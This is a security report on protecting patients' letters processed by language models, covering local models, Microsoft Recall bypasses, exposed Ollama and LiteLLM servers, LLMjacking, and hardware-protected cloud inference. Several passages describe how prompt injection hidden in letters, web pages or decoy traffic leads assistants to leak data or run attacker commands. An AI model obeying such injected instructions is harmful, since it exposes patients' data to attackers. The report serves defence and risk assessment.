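Without that block, a small model may resist injected instructions less well than a large one, although the evidence is thin. Few injected instructions worked on the small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, but that model failed most ordinary tasks and runs in Google's cloud, so this is weak evidence about the models on phones. A hospital that moves from a leading cloud model to a small local one should not assume that the local model's training makes it equally resistant.

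The harm also depends on what the assistant can access. A chat program that can read only one letter can leak only that letter. Developers make local assistants more useful by connecting them to files, the clipboard, the browser and the screen, but each connection increases the data an attacker can steal through a successful injection. If the assistant can run commands, an attacker may also be able to install malware.

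### Other programs on the same device

An attacker who already has a program on the laptop doesn't need to trick the model. Ibrahim and colleagues showed that a program running under the same user account can read prompts from the memory of the software that runs the model. That program could usually open the letter directly, but using the model creates new copies, which may remain after the clerk deletes the original, and a chat history that gathers many letters in one place.

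Browser extensions and web pages can also give attackers access to a local model. Many local models run behind a small server that takes requests from other programs on the machine. cside warns that if the server does not check where requests come from, a script on a web page could try to send its own, and might ask an assistant to summarise private files. cside, whose product monitors such scripts, describes the mechanism but no actual theft. The server should still require a password or key and refuse requests from web pages it does not recognise, since these protections are easy to set up.

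An organisation that runs its own models also has to maintain the software. PromptArmor notes that such an organisation takes over risks that a provider would otherwise handle, including malicious code in downloaded model files and floods of requests that overwhelm the server. A small clinic may have only one technician to do this work, which a large provider gives to specialists.

### Microsoft Recall: a record of everything on the screen

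Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 as a feature of its new Copilot+ PCs. It takes a screenshot every few seconds, extracts the text and builds an index, so that a user can later find something by describing it. At one every five seconds, an eight-hour working day could produce 5,760 screenshots. A letter left open for two minutes could appear in 24 of them, even if the user never gave it to a language model.

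*This Hacker Tool Extracts All the Data Collected by Windows' New Recall* reported that, about two weeks before Recall's planned release on 18 June, security researchers showed that preview versions kept its screenshots in an unencrypted database. Microsoft had presented local storage as a safeguard. Alexander Hagenah, one of the researchers, published TotalRecall, a program that copied the database and the screenshots and searched them for chosen words. In his description of the program, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *TotalRecall*, Hagenah stresses how little skill this took. Malware on the laptop could have done the same and sent the results to an attacker.

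Microsoft postponed the general release of Recall. It announced in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* that volunteers in its Windows Insider programme would test the feature first, and that Recall would decrypt screenshots only after the user had proved their identity.

The full redesign followed in September. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) explains that Recall stays off unless the user turns it on, and that it encrypts each screenshot with a separate key. It also encrypts the search index, which is sensible because attackers can often turn the embeddings in an index back into text. A security chip protects the keys, and only code inside an enclave can use them. The enclave is an area of memory that software beneath Windows closes off even to administrators and the core of Windows.

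When the user searches Recall, the computer checks their face or fingerprint through Windows Hello, Microsoft's sign-in system. The enclave then decrypts the data it needs, runs the search and passes the results to the program that draws the Recall window. That program runs outside the enclave, and Microsoft treats it as untrusted. After a period, the authorisation expires and the user has to sign in again.

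Microsoft released this version of Recall in April 2025. It does not save private browsing in supported browsers, and users can exclude other apps and websites. Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* adds that Recall skips sessions in supported remote-desktop programs. It also says that a filter, on by default, reduces the number of passwords, national identity numbers and card numbers that Recall stores. A diagnosis is probably harder to filter because it has no similarly recognisable format.

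The hospital's own laptops should be safer than the clerk's personal one. According to Microsoft's *Manage Recall*, Windows disables and removes Recall by default on computers that an organisation manages. Administrators can make Recall available but cannot turn on screenshot saving for a user.

### What Hagenah found in 2026

Hagenah's new tool, TotalRecall Reloaded, attacks the program that draws the Recall window, not the encryption or the enclave. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* explains that this program lacks protections that would stop other software in the same user account from inserting code into it. The inserted code requests data from Recall through the normal channels and receives screenshots and text that the enclave has already decrypted. The attacker doesn't need administrator rights.

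The user still has to sign in. Hagenah, quoted in Windows Central's *Why this Windows Recall feature raises real security questions*, says the tool either waits for the user to sign in or prompts them to. According to daily.dev's *Microsoft's Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction*, which summarizes another report, the researcher Kevin Beaumont independently confirmed the problem.

Hagenah reported the issue to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. Microsoft closed the case on 3 April after deciding that it was not a vulnerability. In a statement printed in PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again*, the company says that the tool does not bypass a security boundary or gain unauthorised access, and that time limits and restrictions on repeated requests reduce the harm. Hagenah says the tool can get around the time limit by querying the database repeatedly,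 according to Maruccia's *Open-source tool decrypts all private data collected by Windows Recall*.

Microsoft is right in a narrow sense. The enclave worked as designed, and Microsoft never promised in the published design to protect data after the enclave sent it to Recall's window. Windows also gives programs in the same user account wide access to each other, so closing this gap would probably mean changing much more than Recall. But the same design document says that the time limit restricts malware that tries to "ride along" with a user's sign-in, which is what Hagenah's program does.

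Hagenah also found that, without any Windows Hello check, the tool could retrieve the most recent screenshots, read some information about the database and delete the entire database. This finding fits the design less well, because Microsoft had written that screenshots are available only after the user signs in with Windows Hello.

The redesign still helps a great deal against a thief who steals the laptop, another person with an account on it, or malware on a machine whose owner never opens Recall. It helps much less against malware that can wait for the owner to open Recall. Such malware could take its own screenshots without Recall, but only from the day it arrived. Through Recall, it could also get screenshots from previous months, including those of letters that the clerk read once and never saved.

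Recall's supporting software can create risks even for people who don't use Recall. MDSec's *Total Recall* (2026) describes a flaw involving one of Recall's scheduled tasks. The flaw interested MDSec's testers even with Recall disabled, and in 2025 they used it during simulated attacks on clients to gain the highest level of control over Windows machines.

It is unclear whether criminals have stolen data from Recall. GeekWire's *Microsoft's Windows Recall still raises security red flags* (2026) reports that they have already built malware to steal it, but cites only a researcher's technical overview as evidence. Fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers could run Recall in April 2026, and their owners had to choose to turn it on, which limits the number of possible victims.

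### Stealing the model itself

When a company puts a model on millions of phones, each phone holds a copy of the model's weights. The company can encrypt the weights, but the phone has to decrypt them to run the model, so someone with full control of a phone can probably copy them. Fan and colleagues give the commercial value of the weights as one reason developers prefer to keep their models on servers.

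This theft harms the developer. A competitor could use the model without paying, and an attacker could test thousands of injected instructions on a private copy before trying the best one on a real user. If the developer has already published the weights, there is nothing to steal. Either way, the thief learns nothing about the phone's owner from the weights, because answering questions does not change them. The owner's letters are in the chat history and the search index, which a thief would have to copy separately.

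If a hospital has trained a model on its own records, a stolen copy may contain parts of them. The thief can query it as often as they like, and no provider can limit or notice the attempts. Ronaghi and colleagues' results show how much such a model can reveal to someone who knows only a few details about a patient. If the hospital started from a public model, the thief also has both the original and the hospital's version, which the membership inference attack of Ilić and colleagues requires.

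Putting a copy of such a model on every laptop is less safe than keeping one copy on a well-guarded server. If the hospital had 200 laptops and lost 1% of them each year, it would lose two copies of the model annually. Disk encryption would protect those copies only if the laptops were switched off.

### Local and cloud risks compared

The table compares a model that runs entirely on the clerk's laptop with one that runs at a provider.

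| Threat | Effect of running locally | Condition or remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's logs, staff and court orders | Removes it | The software must not send harder requests to the cloud |
| Routers, resellers and breached hosting companies | Removes it | Same condition |
| Eavesdroppers who analyse streamed answers | Removes it | Same condition |
| Other customers who probe a shared cache | Removes it | The hospital must not share the model between users carelessly |
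| Reconstruction of the prompt from activations | Does not arise | It returns if the laptop runs only part of the model |
| Hidden instructions in letters and web pages | Leaves it unchanged, or makes it worse if the local model is easier to fool | Limit the assistant's tools and files |
| Chat windows and tools that send data out | Leaves it unchanged | Block the program's outgoing connections |
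| Malware that opens the original letter | Leaves it unchanged | Keep the laptop free of malware |
| Copies of prompts in the laptop's memory and on its disk | Adds it | Delete chat histories and encrypt the disk |
| Web pages and extensions that query a local model server | Adds it | Require a key for each request |
| Malicious model files and neglected updates | Adds it | Download from trusted sources and assign someone to maintain the software |
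| Searchable records of past activity, such as Recall's | Adds it if the user turns the feature on | Leave it off on machines that handle patients' data |
| Theft of the model's weights | Adds it | It exposes patients only if the hospital trained the model on their records |

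## Exposed model servers and gateways

After Dragos's experiment, Moore advised organisations to run models on their own machines where possible. A hospital that does so needs a model server, which runs the model and answers requests from staff computers. Many organisations add a gateway, software that checks who sent each request and forwards it to one of several models, some of which may still run on outside providers' machines. An assistant that searches documents also needs an index, and the model itself is a downloaded file.

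| Part | Sensitive data in it | What an intruder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model server | Prompts and answers in memory, passwords in its settings | Use the model, and read memory or files if the software has a flaw |
| Gateway | Keys to every connected provider, all prompts and answers passing through, any logs | Run up bills, read or alter the traffic, use connected tools |
| Document index | Embeddings, and usually the passages themselves | Search or copy the hospital's files |
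| Downloaded model file | None, unless the hospital trained the model on its records | Run code on the server, if the intruder made the file |

A gateway hides the providers' keys from staff and lets an administrator cut off one person's access without affecting the others. But it also gathers all those keys in one place. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* notes that a single gateway may hold keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Azure and Gemini.

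### How a local tool becomes a public server

Ollama, the local model program whose chat window PromptArmor found to leak data, accepts requests only from the machine it runs on by default. It requires no login, which is reasonable on a laptop with one user. But a technician who wants other hospital computers to use the model can change one setting to let Ollama accept requests from other machines. If the machine running Ollama has a public internet address and no firewall blocks the requests, anyone on the internet can then use Ollama.

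Technicians can also expose a server by accident. Many install Ollama with Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the example command in Ollama's instructions makes the server reachable from other machines. Docker routes traffic around rules set in ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, so a technician may wrongly believe that the firewall is protecting the server.

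A stranger who finds such a server can list its models, run them, copy them and add new ones. Users have been asking for a built-in login since October 2023. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) summarises Ollama's answer as "use a proxy", meaning that owners should put other software in front of the server to check passwords. LeakIX argues that a login would stop strangers from reaching Ollama's bugs, though it would not remove them.

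Some exposed model servers may not keep prompts in-house. Cornelißen reports that 79% of the open Ollama servers in a November 2026 scan listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. A clerk who used such a model to process a letter would send the letter to an outside company.

### How many servers are open?

The best-known count, from *Silent Brothers*, a joint project by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, is 175,108 different Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days, though they were not all online at once. About 63,000 appeared only once. Some 23,000 appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for about three-quarters of all observations. Scanners usually recognise a host by its internet address, so they may count a home computer several times if its address changes.

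Later counts vary widely. LeakIX found 12,269 servers without a login in February 2026. In May, the security company Cyera put the number above 300,000, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026). Cornelißen reports the latest count, a scan by the security company Rapid7 on 10 November that found 7,675. Because the companies used different methods and periods, these figures cannot show whether the number rose or fell.

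Repeated searches are better evidence of a trend than single ones. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack repeated Cisco's September 2025 search in April 2026 and found more than 25,000 servers, up from 1,139, though part of the increase came from improvements in the search engine. Underhill (2026), in *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*, reports that the number of exposed AI tools of all kinds grew by more than 60% in nine months. Some of the servers are probably decoys meant to attract attackers. In *Ollama Drama*, Censys found more than half of the open Ollama hosts on one Amazon network and suspected that many were decoys.

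An open model server does not necessarily expose documents or let strangers run code. In Ollama, the program that sends a request also supplies the tools and runs the calls. SentinelLABS found that 48% of hosts advertised tool calling and took this as a sign that they could run code and reach other systems, but the figure only measures how many hosts have models that support tool calling. Rapid7 found embedding models on 28% of the servers in its scan and suspects that many of these serve searches of internal documents. The documents are stored in a separate index, which may or may not be open.

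### What decoy servers record

Security companies study attackers with honeypots, decoy servers that imitate real ones and record every request. A session is one recorded exchange between a visitor and a decoy and can be as short as a single question.

GreyNoise ran decoy servers that imitated Ollama and recorded 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses produced 80,469 of them, or 88%, in eleven days. Requests from these addresses tried the names of more than 73 models and contained harmless prompts, most often "hi" or a question about the number of US states. The answers help an attacker identify the model without raising an alarm.

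The session total measures how much traffic the decoys attracted, not how many organisations lost anything. The decoys held no patients' letters, so none of these sessions had a victim, and a single program can produce 30,000 sessions by sending the same question repeatedly.

GreyNoise believes that a professional attacker was compiling a list of targets, because the same two addresses had previously been used in attempts to exploit more than 200 other flaws. Didier Stevens of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, independently saw the question about US states. In IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026), Stevens calls it a search for open models, "not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them". GreyNoise thinks security researchers were probably behind a smaller campaign that tried to make servers contact outside addresses.

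*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes 35,000 sessions that Pillar Security's decoys recorded over 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026. It links part of this traffic to silver.inc, a marketplace that resold access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40 to 60%. The marketplace's operators typically tested a server two to eight hours after scanners found it. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate group looking for servers that connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

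The GreyNoise and Pillar studies may partly describe the same people. One of GreyNoise's two busiest addresses, with 30,514 sessions, falls within a block of 256 internet addresses that Pillar attributes to silver.inc. The studies' totals are therefore not independent evidence of two large waves of attackers.

Wiz's study, published in August 2026, covers 90 days and gives more detail on what intruders do after they get in. Its decoys imitated LiteLLM, Ollama and several programs for building agents or searching embeddings. Some intruders installed cryptocurrency-mining software. Others copied a gateway's master key from the running program's memory and checked which companies' models the key gave access to. A third group apparently used prompts to make agents run a command that contacted the attacker's server, which would confirm that the agent obeyed. Wiz did not capture those prompts and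 inferred them from the commands that ran. The study also does not report the number of attacks, so it cannot show how common any of this is.

### The LiteLLM flaws

LiteLLM is a popular open-source gateway. A hospital would store its provider keys in LiteLLM and give each employee or application a virtual key, which works only at the gateway and can have its own spending limit. A master key controls the gateway. LiteLLM accepts or rejects each request by looking up the caller's key in its database.

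From version 1.81.16 until the fix in 1.83.7, LiteLLM inserted the caller's key directly into the text of the database query it ran during the key check. This allowed SQL injection by attackers without a valid key. According to *CVE-2026-42208 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database, an attacker could read the gateway's database and might be able to change it. LiteLLM's developers fixed the flaw with a parameterised query.

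Clark (2026) reports in *CVE-2026-42208* that the security company Sysdig saw somebody try the attack 36 hours after the warning appeared in GitHub's global database of flaws, which was a little over five days after LiteLLM's developers had first posted it. The attacker went directly to the three tables that hold the virtual and master keys, the providers' keys and the gateway's settings, which typically include the database password. Sysdig saw nobody use a stolen key afterwards, and Clark calls the episode "not a confirmed compromise".

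On 8 May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and gave federal agencies three days to act. The listing does not show how many organisations the attackers hit or what they took.

Three other LiteLLM flaws also came into use in 2026:

| Flaw | What failed | What an intruder could gain | Known use |
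|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42208 | The key check treated the caller's text as part of a database command | Virtual, master and provider keys | CISA listing in May |
| CVE-2026-42271 | A function for testing tool connections ran commands for anyone with a valid key | The ability to run programs on the gateway's machine | CISA listing in June, and miners on Wiz's decoys |
| CVE-2026-59822 | A failed login check produced an unrestricted user instead of a refusal | Full access to the gateway's MCP functions | Attempts on Wiz's decoys |
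| CVE-2026-40217 | Ordinary keys could become administrators' credentials | Control of the gateway | One intrusion that Google's Mandiant investigated |

In the second case, LiteLLM checked who the caller was, but not whether that person should have such power. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* explains that an ordinary user's key was enough. Researchers then found that a flaw in Starlette, which LiteLLM uses to handle web requests, removed the need for any key. Wiz reports that outside researchers have linked the Qilin ransomware group to attacks that combine the two flaws.

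An intruder who controls the gateway can read the cardiologist's letter as it passes through, just as a router's operator can.

### Stolen computing power and stolen data

LLMjacking is the use of other people's models at their expense. The bills victims receive are strong evidence that it happens. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled several cases in 2026 at banks, retailers and other companies, with losses of up to $1 million. One attacker, who supplied an illicit service that charges about $60 a month, made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours.

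Wiz tracked two keys stolen in the autumn's break-ins at hosting companies. According to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), somebody tested each key within 30 minutes of the theft, but heavy use began only days later. One key was then used for about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. A company that notices the test has time to cancel the key before most of the charges build up.

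Most of Mandiant's cases began with a stolen cloud credential, not an open Ollama server. A stranger with access to an open server uses up its owner's electricity and processor time, but can run up service charges only if the server is also signed in to a paid service.

Exposure is certain, but the evidence for data theft is weaker. In *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (The Hacker News, 2026), the security company Intruder describes finding a user's complete chat history and more than 90 open systems for managing agents, in sectors including government and finance. The researchers could see this data but do not report that a criminal had taken it.

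Rapid7 found traces of strangers on 4,209 of the 7,675 open servers in its study (55%), mostly models that the owners had probably not installed. Researchers like those GreyNoise suspected may have left some of these traces. On 55 servers, model names contained disguised paths to files such as password files and Amazon credentials. These are signs of attempts to obtain the files, but Cornelißen stresses that they do not prove anyone succeeded. In one of Mandiant's cases, an intruder searched a company's data warehouse for passwords and sensitive columns, then carried out operations in its cloud storage that the investigators associate with data theft. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers built an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

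The evidence therefore shows widespread theft of computing power, definite exposure of data and only scattered theft of data. Part of that difference may come from what people can detect, since they notice a million-dollar bill but a stranger can copy a chat history without adding to it.

Ollama versions before 0.17.1 could read past the end of their allotted memory when loading a malformed model file, and a stranger could trigger this flaw on an open server without logging in. ThaiCERT's notice warns that this may expose sensitive information. That could include the clerk's letter, since Ibrahim and colleagues found prompts remaining in the memory of such programs. *Ollama < 0.17.1*, a page from the testing company Pentest-Tools, says the flaw is not in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

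### Model files that run code

A model file should contain only numbers, but some formats can also carry a program. Many developers used to save models with pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. Those instructions can call other functions on the machine, so an attacker's code can run as soon as someone loads the file. Safetensors, a safer format, stores the name, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the numbers. The loading program copies the numbers into memory and does not run any instructions from the file. Safetensors does not protect a hospital that agrees to run extra code supplied with the model, or one whose loading program has a bug like Ollama's.

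### Keeping strangers out

Nearly all these attacks require a stranger to reach the server. A hospital can keep its model server and gateway on an internal network, require a login even there, and check from an outside connection that neither responds. Blocking outgoing connections that the server does not need would also stop it from fetching a stranger's model. Low spending limits on provider keys would cap the bill if the keys were stolen, but would not protect the data.

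Closing a server that has already been exposed is not enough. Clark advises replacing every key in any vulnerable gateway that was reachable from the internet, even without proof of theft. For an Ollama server with unexplained models, Cornelißen recommends saving the evidence, changing all credentials accessible from the machine and rebuilding it. If the incident exposed patients' data, a hospital in the European Union may have to notify the authorities, generally within 72 hours of learning of it.

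## Hardware-protected inference in the cloud

A hospital that does not want to maintain its own model server could use a cloud service that uses a trusted execution environment (TEE). The TEE would prevent the operator from reading prompts, including the patient's letter, even though the operator owns the machines. Matthew Green, on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), describes the aim as replacing "I promise not to look" with "I can't".

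Apple has run a hardware-protected inference service, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024. Google has a similar service called Private AI Compute, and Meta has one for WhatsApp called Private Processing. They handle work too demanding for a phone, such as summarising a long recording. All three serve only the companies' own products, so a hospital, for example, could not connect its software to them, but their published designs show what this kind of protection involves.

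### One request, step by step

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a guide that the company last updated in October 2026, describes each stage of a request. With a service built the same way, the clerk's letter would travel as follows:

1. The clerk's application obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that it belongs to a genuine customer without showing which one. It contacts the service through another company's relay, which hides the hospital's internet address.
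2. A load balancer picks a machine without knowing who is asking. On it runs a confidential virtual machine, a complete operating system whose memory the processor encrypts and closes to everything else on the machine.
3. Software inside the virtual machine creates a fresh pair of keys. The private key never leaves. The processor signs an attestation, a statement of which software is running and which public key belongs to it.
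4. The application checks the attestation and refuses to continue if anything is wrong.
5. The application and the virtual machine agree on an encryption key, and the application encrypts the letter with it. The relay and the load balancer carry the letter but cannot read it.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the letter and passes it to a GPU over another encrypted channel, having checked the GPU's own attestation at start-up. The model works on plain text.
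7. The virtual machine encrypts the summary, returns it and keeps nothing. It does not reuse the key-value cache between requests, so other customers cannot detect the letter by timing their own answers.

Everything depends on the signed statement in step 3. In simplified form it is

report = Sign(*m*, *v*, H(*pk*), H(*b*))

Here H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. The measurement *m* is a fingerprint of the software that started, so changing one character of that software changes *m*. The version of the chip's own firmware is *v*, the public key is *pk*, and *b* is a bundle of further evidence, including a random number the application just sent. The fingerprint of *pk* prevents someone on the network from substituting another key, and the random number prevents anyone from presenting an old report as new. The application traces the signature back to a root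 key of AMD, the processor's maker, and checks that the software is listed in a public log kept by the internet company Cloudflare.

### What attestation proves

If the chip's signing key is still secret, attestation proves that a genuine processor started software with a particular fingerprint and that this software holds the key for decrypting the user's data. It does not prove that the software keeps the data private. A program that copied all the data it received to its operator would also have a valid fingerprint, so someone still has to review its code.

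The fingerprint also has to cover everything that affects security, and in Meta's system it at first did not. The security company Trail of Bits audited the system before launch and describes the main problems in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). The virtual machine loaded some settings after the processor had taken the fingerprint, so a malicious employee could have added a setting that made the machine load spying software, and the attestation would still have passed. The fingerprint also did not cover the tables that describe a machine's hardware to its operating system, so false entries could have introduced a fake device with access to protected memory.

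Two other flaws concerned the check. Meta's app accepted the version number that the firmware gave for itself, though compromised firmware could give a false one. The report also contained no random number from the phone, so an attacker who broke into one TEE once could have copied its report and keys and used them to run a convincing fake server indefinitely.

Meta fixed all four problems. Trail of Bits' audit, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), found 28 issues, eight of them high severity. Meta resolved 16 before launch, partly addressed four, and left eight minor ones open. heise online's *Writing Help* adds 21 findings from another security company, NCC Group, and reports a total of 49 vulnerabilities. That total overstates the danger, since Trail of Bits classes 12 of its 28 findings as informational.

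Smaller services may attest to much less. Bednar's *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* describes a check of a commercial "private inference" service in August 2026. The service's gateway assembled its code at start-up instead of running a fixed program that the attestation could identify. The attestation would not have shown whether someone had inserted a key for remote administration. The settings allowed error logs that could expose pieces of failed requests, and the attestation did not cover the model's weights. Bednar still considers the attestation substantially more evidence than an ordinary service gives, but a customer who saw only the words "private inference" would expect more.

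Attestation also cannot show that the model will resist an instruction hidden in the letter. Meta argues that prompt injection exposes nothing to outsiders because features built on its system do not share data with anyone. But the same guide describes an optional web search in which the model writes a query and the system sends it, unencrypted, to Meta's ordinary servers and then to a search company. Each prompt can produce up to five queries of up to 100 characters each, which together could hold a patient's name, diagnosis and medication. The attacker who hid the instruction would not normally receive the queries, but Meta and the search company would. Users can read the queries afterwards or turn the search off.

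### Apple, Google and Meta compared

Apple allows the most outside inspection. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish the software of every production version, and Apple devices send data only to machines whose fingerprints match a public log. The machines have no remote shell (a way for administrators to log in and run commands) and no general-purpose logging.

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) objected that these guarantees are limited because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. A user who distrusts Apple gains little from Apple's signature. Apple partly answered this objection in June 2026, when it extended the service to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, at least two independent manufacturers vouch for the software on any component there that could leak user data. Apple phased in these protections over the summer, so early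 requests did not have all of them. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Apple planned an updated security guide for later in the year.

Google's design protects mainly against the company's own employees. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results of NCC Group's 100 person-days of work on it. The phone encrypts to a key held in a Google key store, which decrypts only for servers that another Google system has approved after checking their attestation. The phone does not check the attestation directly. A single rogue administrator could not get around this arrangement, but Google as a whole could, by approving a modified server.

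Anderson and colleagues call that power unavoidable because Google also designs the chips that run the model. This is true of the chips, but Apple and Meta go further than Google on software, because their apps refuse to connect to software missing from a public log. In November 2025 Google published only fingerprints of its programs, which show that a program has changed but not what changed in it. Google planned to let outside experts examine the attestation evidence.

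The review also had limits. It excluded the AMD-based platform that isolates most of the servers, and the reviewers checked that crashes would not expose user data by watching over a shared screen as Google crashed three programs. They also found a timing leak in the relay that might identify users under certain conditions. Google considers the leak hard to exploit because so many people use the system at once.

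Meta buys its processors from AMD and Nvidia, so it would need a manufacturer's help to forge an attestation outright. Meta lets eligible researchers inspect its programs but keeps its models and their standing instructions private. Trail of Bits notes that Meta has made progress towards letting outsiders rebuild the published software and confirm that it matches, but has not fully achieved this.

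| | Apple | Google (November 2025) | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | Apple's own; in Google's data centres, Intel's and Nvidia's | AMD's, and Google's own AI chips | AMD's and Nvidia's |
| Who checks the attestation | The user's device | Google's servers | The user's device |
| Code open to inspection | All production software, within 90 days | Fingerprints only | Programs, for eligible researchers |
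| Logs that leave the protected area | Fixed, pre-approved entries | Entries with variable text removed | Messages on an approved list |
| Outside scrutiny | Public research tools and bug bounties | NCC Group | NCC Group and Trail of Bits |

These protections do not hide the size and timing of encrypted messages. NCC Group points out that Google's system adds no padding, so an observer can work out the length of a request and its answer.

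### Reading keys off the memory bus

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the hardware. Two similar attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared a few weeks earlier. According to SecurityWeek, a TEE.fail attacker needs physical access to the server and places a device called an interposer between the processor and its memory to record the traffic. CyberInsider reports that the researchers built theirs from riser boards and second-hand measuring equipment for less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000.

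The traffic is encrypted, but the encryption is deterministic:

encrypted block = E(key, address, data)

The same data at the same address therefore always looks the same, so an eavesdropper can see when a value repeats but cannot read it. By matching these repetitions to the known steps of a program that is signing something, the eavesdropper can work out the secret signing key.

According to The Hacker News (2025), researchers extracted keys from Intel's and AMD's current TEEs, including, in some cases, attestation keys from fully updated machines. Someone with a stolen attestation key can sign reports that falsely identify an ordinary server as a protected one, and users who trust those reports will send the server data it can read. The researchers also ran AI workloads without protection while passing the attestation check for Nvidia's GPUs.

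SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue mitigations. Trail of Bits notes that AMD's threat model doesn't fully cover advanced physical attacks, so the product did not fail by AMD's own standard. Customers could easily have expected protection from such attacks, because the industry definition that Meta quotes lists "anyone else with physical access to the hardware" among the people a TEE should keep out. An Ars Technica report copied by Wombatech (2025) blames exaggerated promises from the manufacturers and the companies that use their chips.

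The companies that run these services have tried to make a stolen key less useful. Meta publishes a list of the processors it uses, so a key extracted from a chip that an attacker bought should not work against WhatsApp. Apple keeps a similar ledger of its hardware at Google. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that Apple considers confidential computing, the industry's name for TEE-based protection, insufficient without such measures. Apple has also drawn up a four-level scale for cloud AI security, which is sensible but written to describe Apple's own practices. The top level requires defences against hardware tampering and side channels.

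GPUs may be the next target. Meta acknowledges that the Nvidia H100 does not encrypt its own memory or the links between GPUs that share a large model. Meta considers this acceptable partly because the links are very fast and nobody sells equipment for tapping them. This is a weak defence because the price of tapping ordinary server memory fell quickly.

Some attacks need no physical access. The timeline in Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, which in 2023 became the first software-only attack to defeat the integrity protection of AMD's TEE, and two attacks on Intel's TEE in 2024. In February 2025, Google found a flaw that let malicious low-level code load on AMD processors. Updates can fix such flaws, so the attestation should include the version number *v*. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* describes a five-month joint search by Intel and Google in 2025 for further flaws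 in the technology Apple now uses in Google's data centres.

### Who can still read the letter

Protection is strongest against a curious employee of the operator, who would have to defeat the encryption, the attestation check and the log at once, or find a mistake like those in Meta's first version.

Spying by the operating company itself is harder to stop, because the company writes the software. Apple or Meta could release a version that copied letters, perhaps under a government order, and sign and log it correctly. Researchers would probably find out, but maybe not soon, because Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish what it has logged. The log deters an operator that fears exposure, but it does not prevent a single spying release.

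A thief with an interposer in the data centre could probably read what passes through one machine. Apple and Meta try to prevent the thief from choosing whose data that is. If a service distributes 10 million requests a day at random among 5,000 machines, a thief who controls one machine has a 0.02% chance of receiving any particular request but still collects about 2,000 a day. Anonymous routing does little to protect patients whose medical letters are among those requests, since the letters name them.

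Hardware protection makes a large difference against a remote intruder. The thieves whom Dragos caught at hosting companies apparently copied prompts as they entered the hosts' systems. If the customers had encrypted their prompts to a key inside a TEE, the thieves would have copied ciphertext. To read the prompts, they would have needed a flaw in the small amount of software inside the TEE. Such a flaw would be serious in Meta's system, where each virtual machine serves many users.

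Green thinks private inference probably protects data from the provider as claimed, but worries about what happens when an assistant acts. In Green's example, an assistant arranging a dinner searches its owner's messages for the guests' allergies, then sends a public search model thirty facts about the guests, including one guest's affair. The affair is disclosed even though the TEE worked perfectly. A reader replied that Apple's models have no direct access to the internet, but gave no source. Whether that is true matters a great deal for Apple's users, but the hospital can prevent this kind of leak by giving its summarising tool no way to contact anyone.

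### Hiding the data from the GPU

Protected GPUs are expensive, and model developers do not want customers to see their weights. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Talaria, a system that uses ordinary GPUs. Talaria gives the customer a confidential virtual machine at the cloud provider. That machine holds the prompt and the key-value cache and does the steps that need no weights, such as comparing tokens and choosing the next one. The provider's GPU does the heavy multiplication by the weights.

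A server that sees a model's intermediate numbers can reconstruct nearly all of a prompt, as Fan and Wang's team showed for models split between a phone and a server. Talaria therefore adds a random mask *M* to the private numbers *E* before sending them. The GPU multiplies the sum by the weights *W* and returns

(*E* + *M*)*W* = *EW* + *MW*

To get *EW*, the virtual machine has to subtract *MW* without having *W*. It sends the GPU a fixed matrix *B* once, in advance, and stores the product *BW*. For each new token, it generates a secret random matrix *S* and uses the mask *M* = *SB*. It can then compute *MW* as *S*(*BW*). Because *B* has fewer rows than columns, *BW* does not reveal all of *W*.

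In tests on four text datasets, the best existing attack recovered an average of 97.56% of prompt tokens without protection and 1.34% with Talaria. For patients' notes, the rate fell from 98.64% to 1.53%. Talaria did not change the model's answers, whereas the noise-based defences for split models made them worse.

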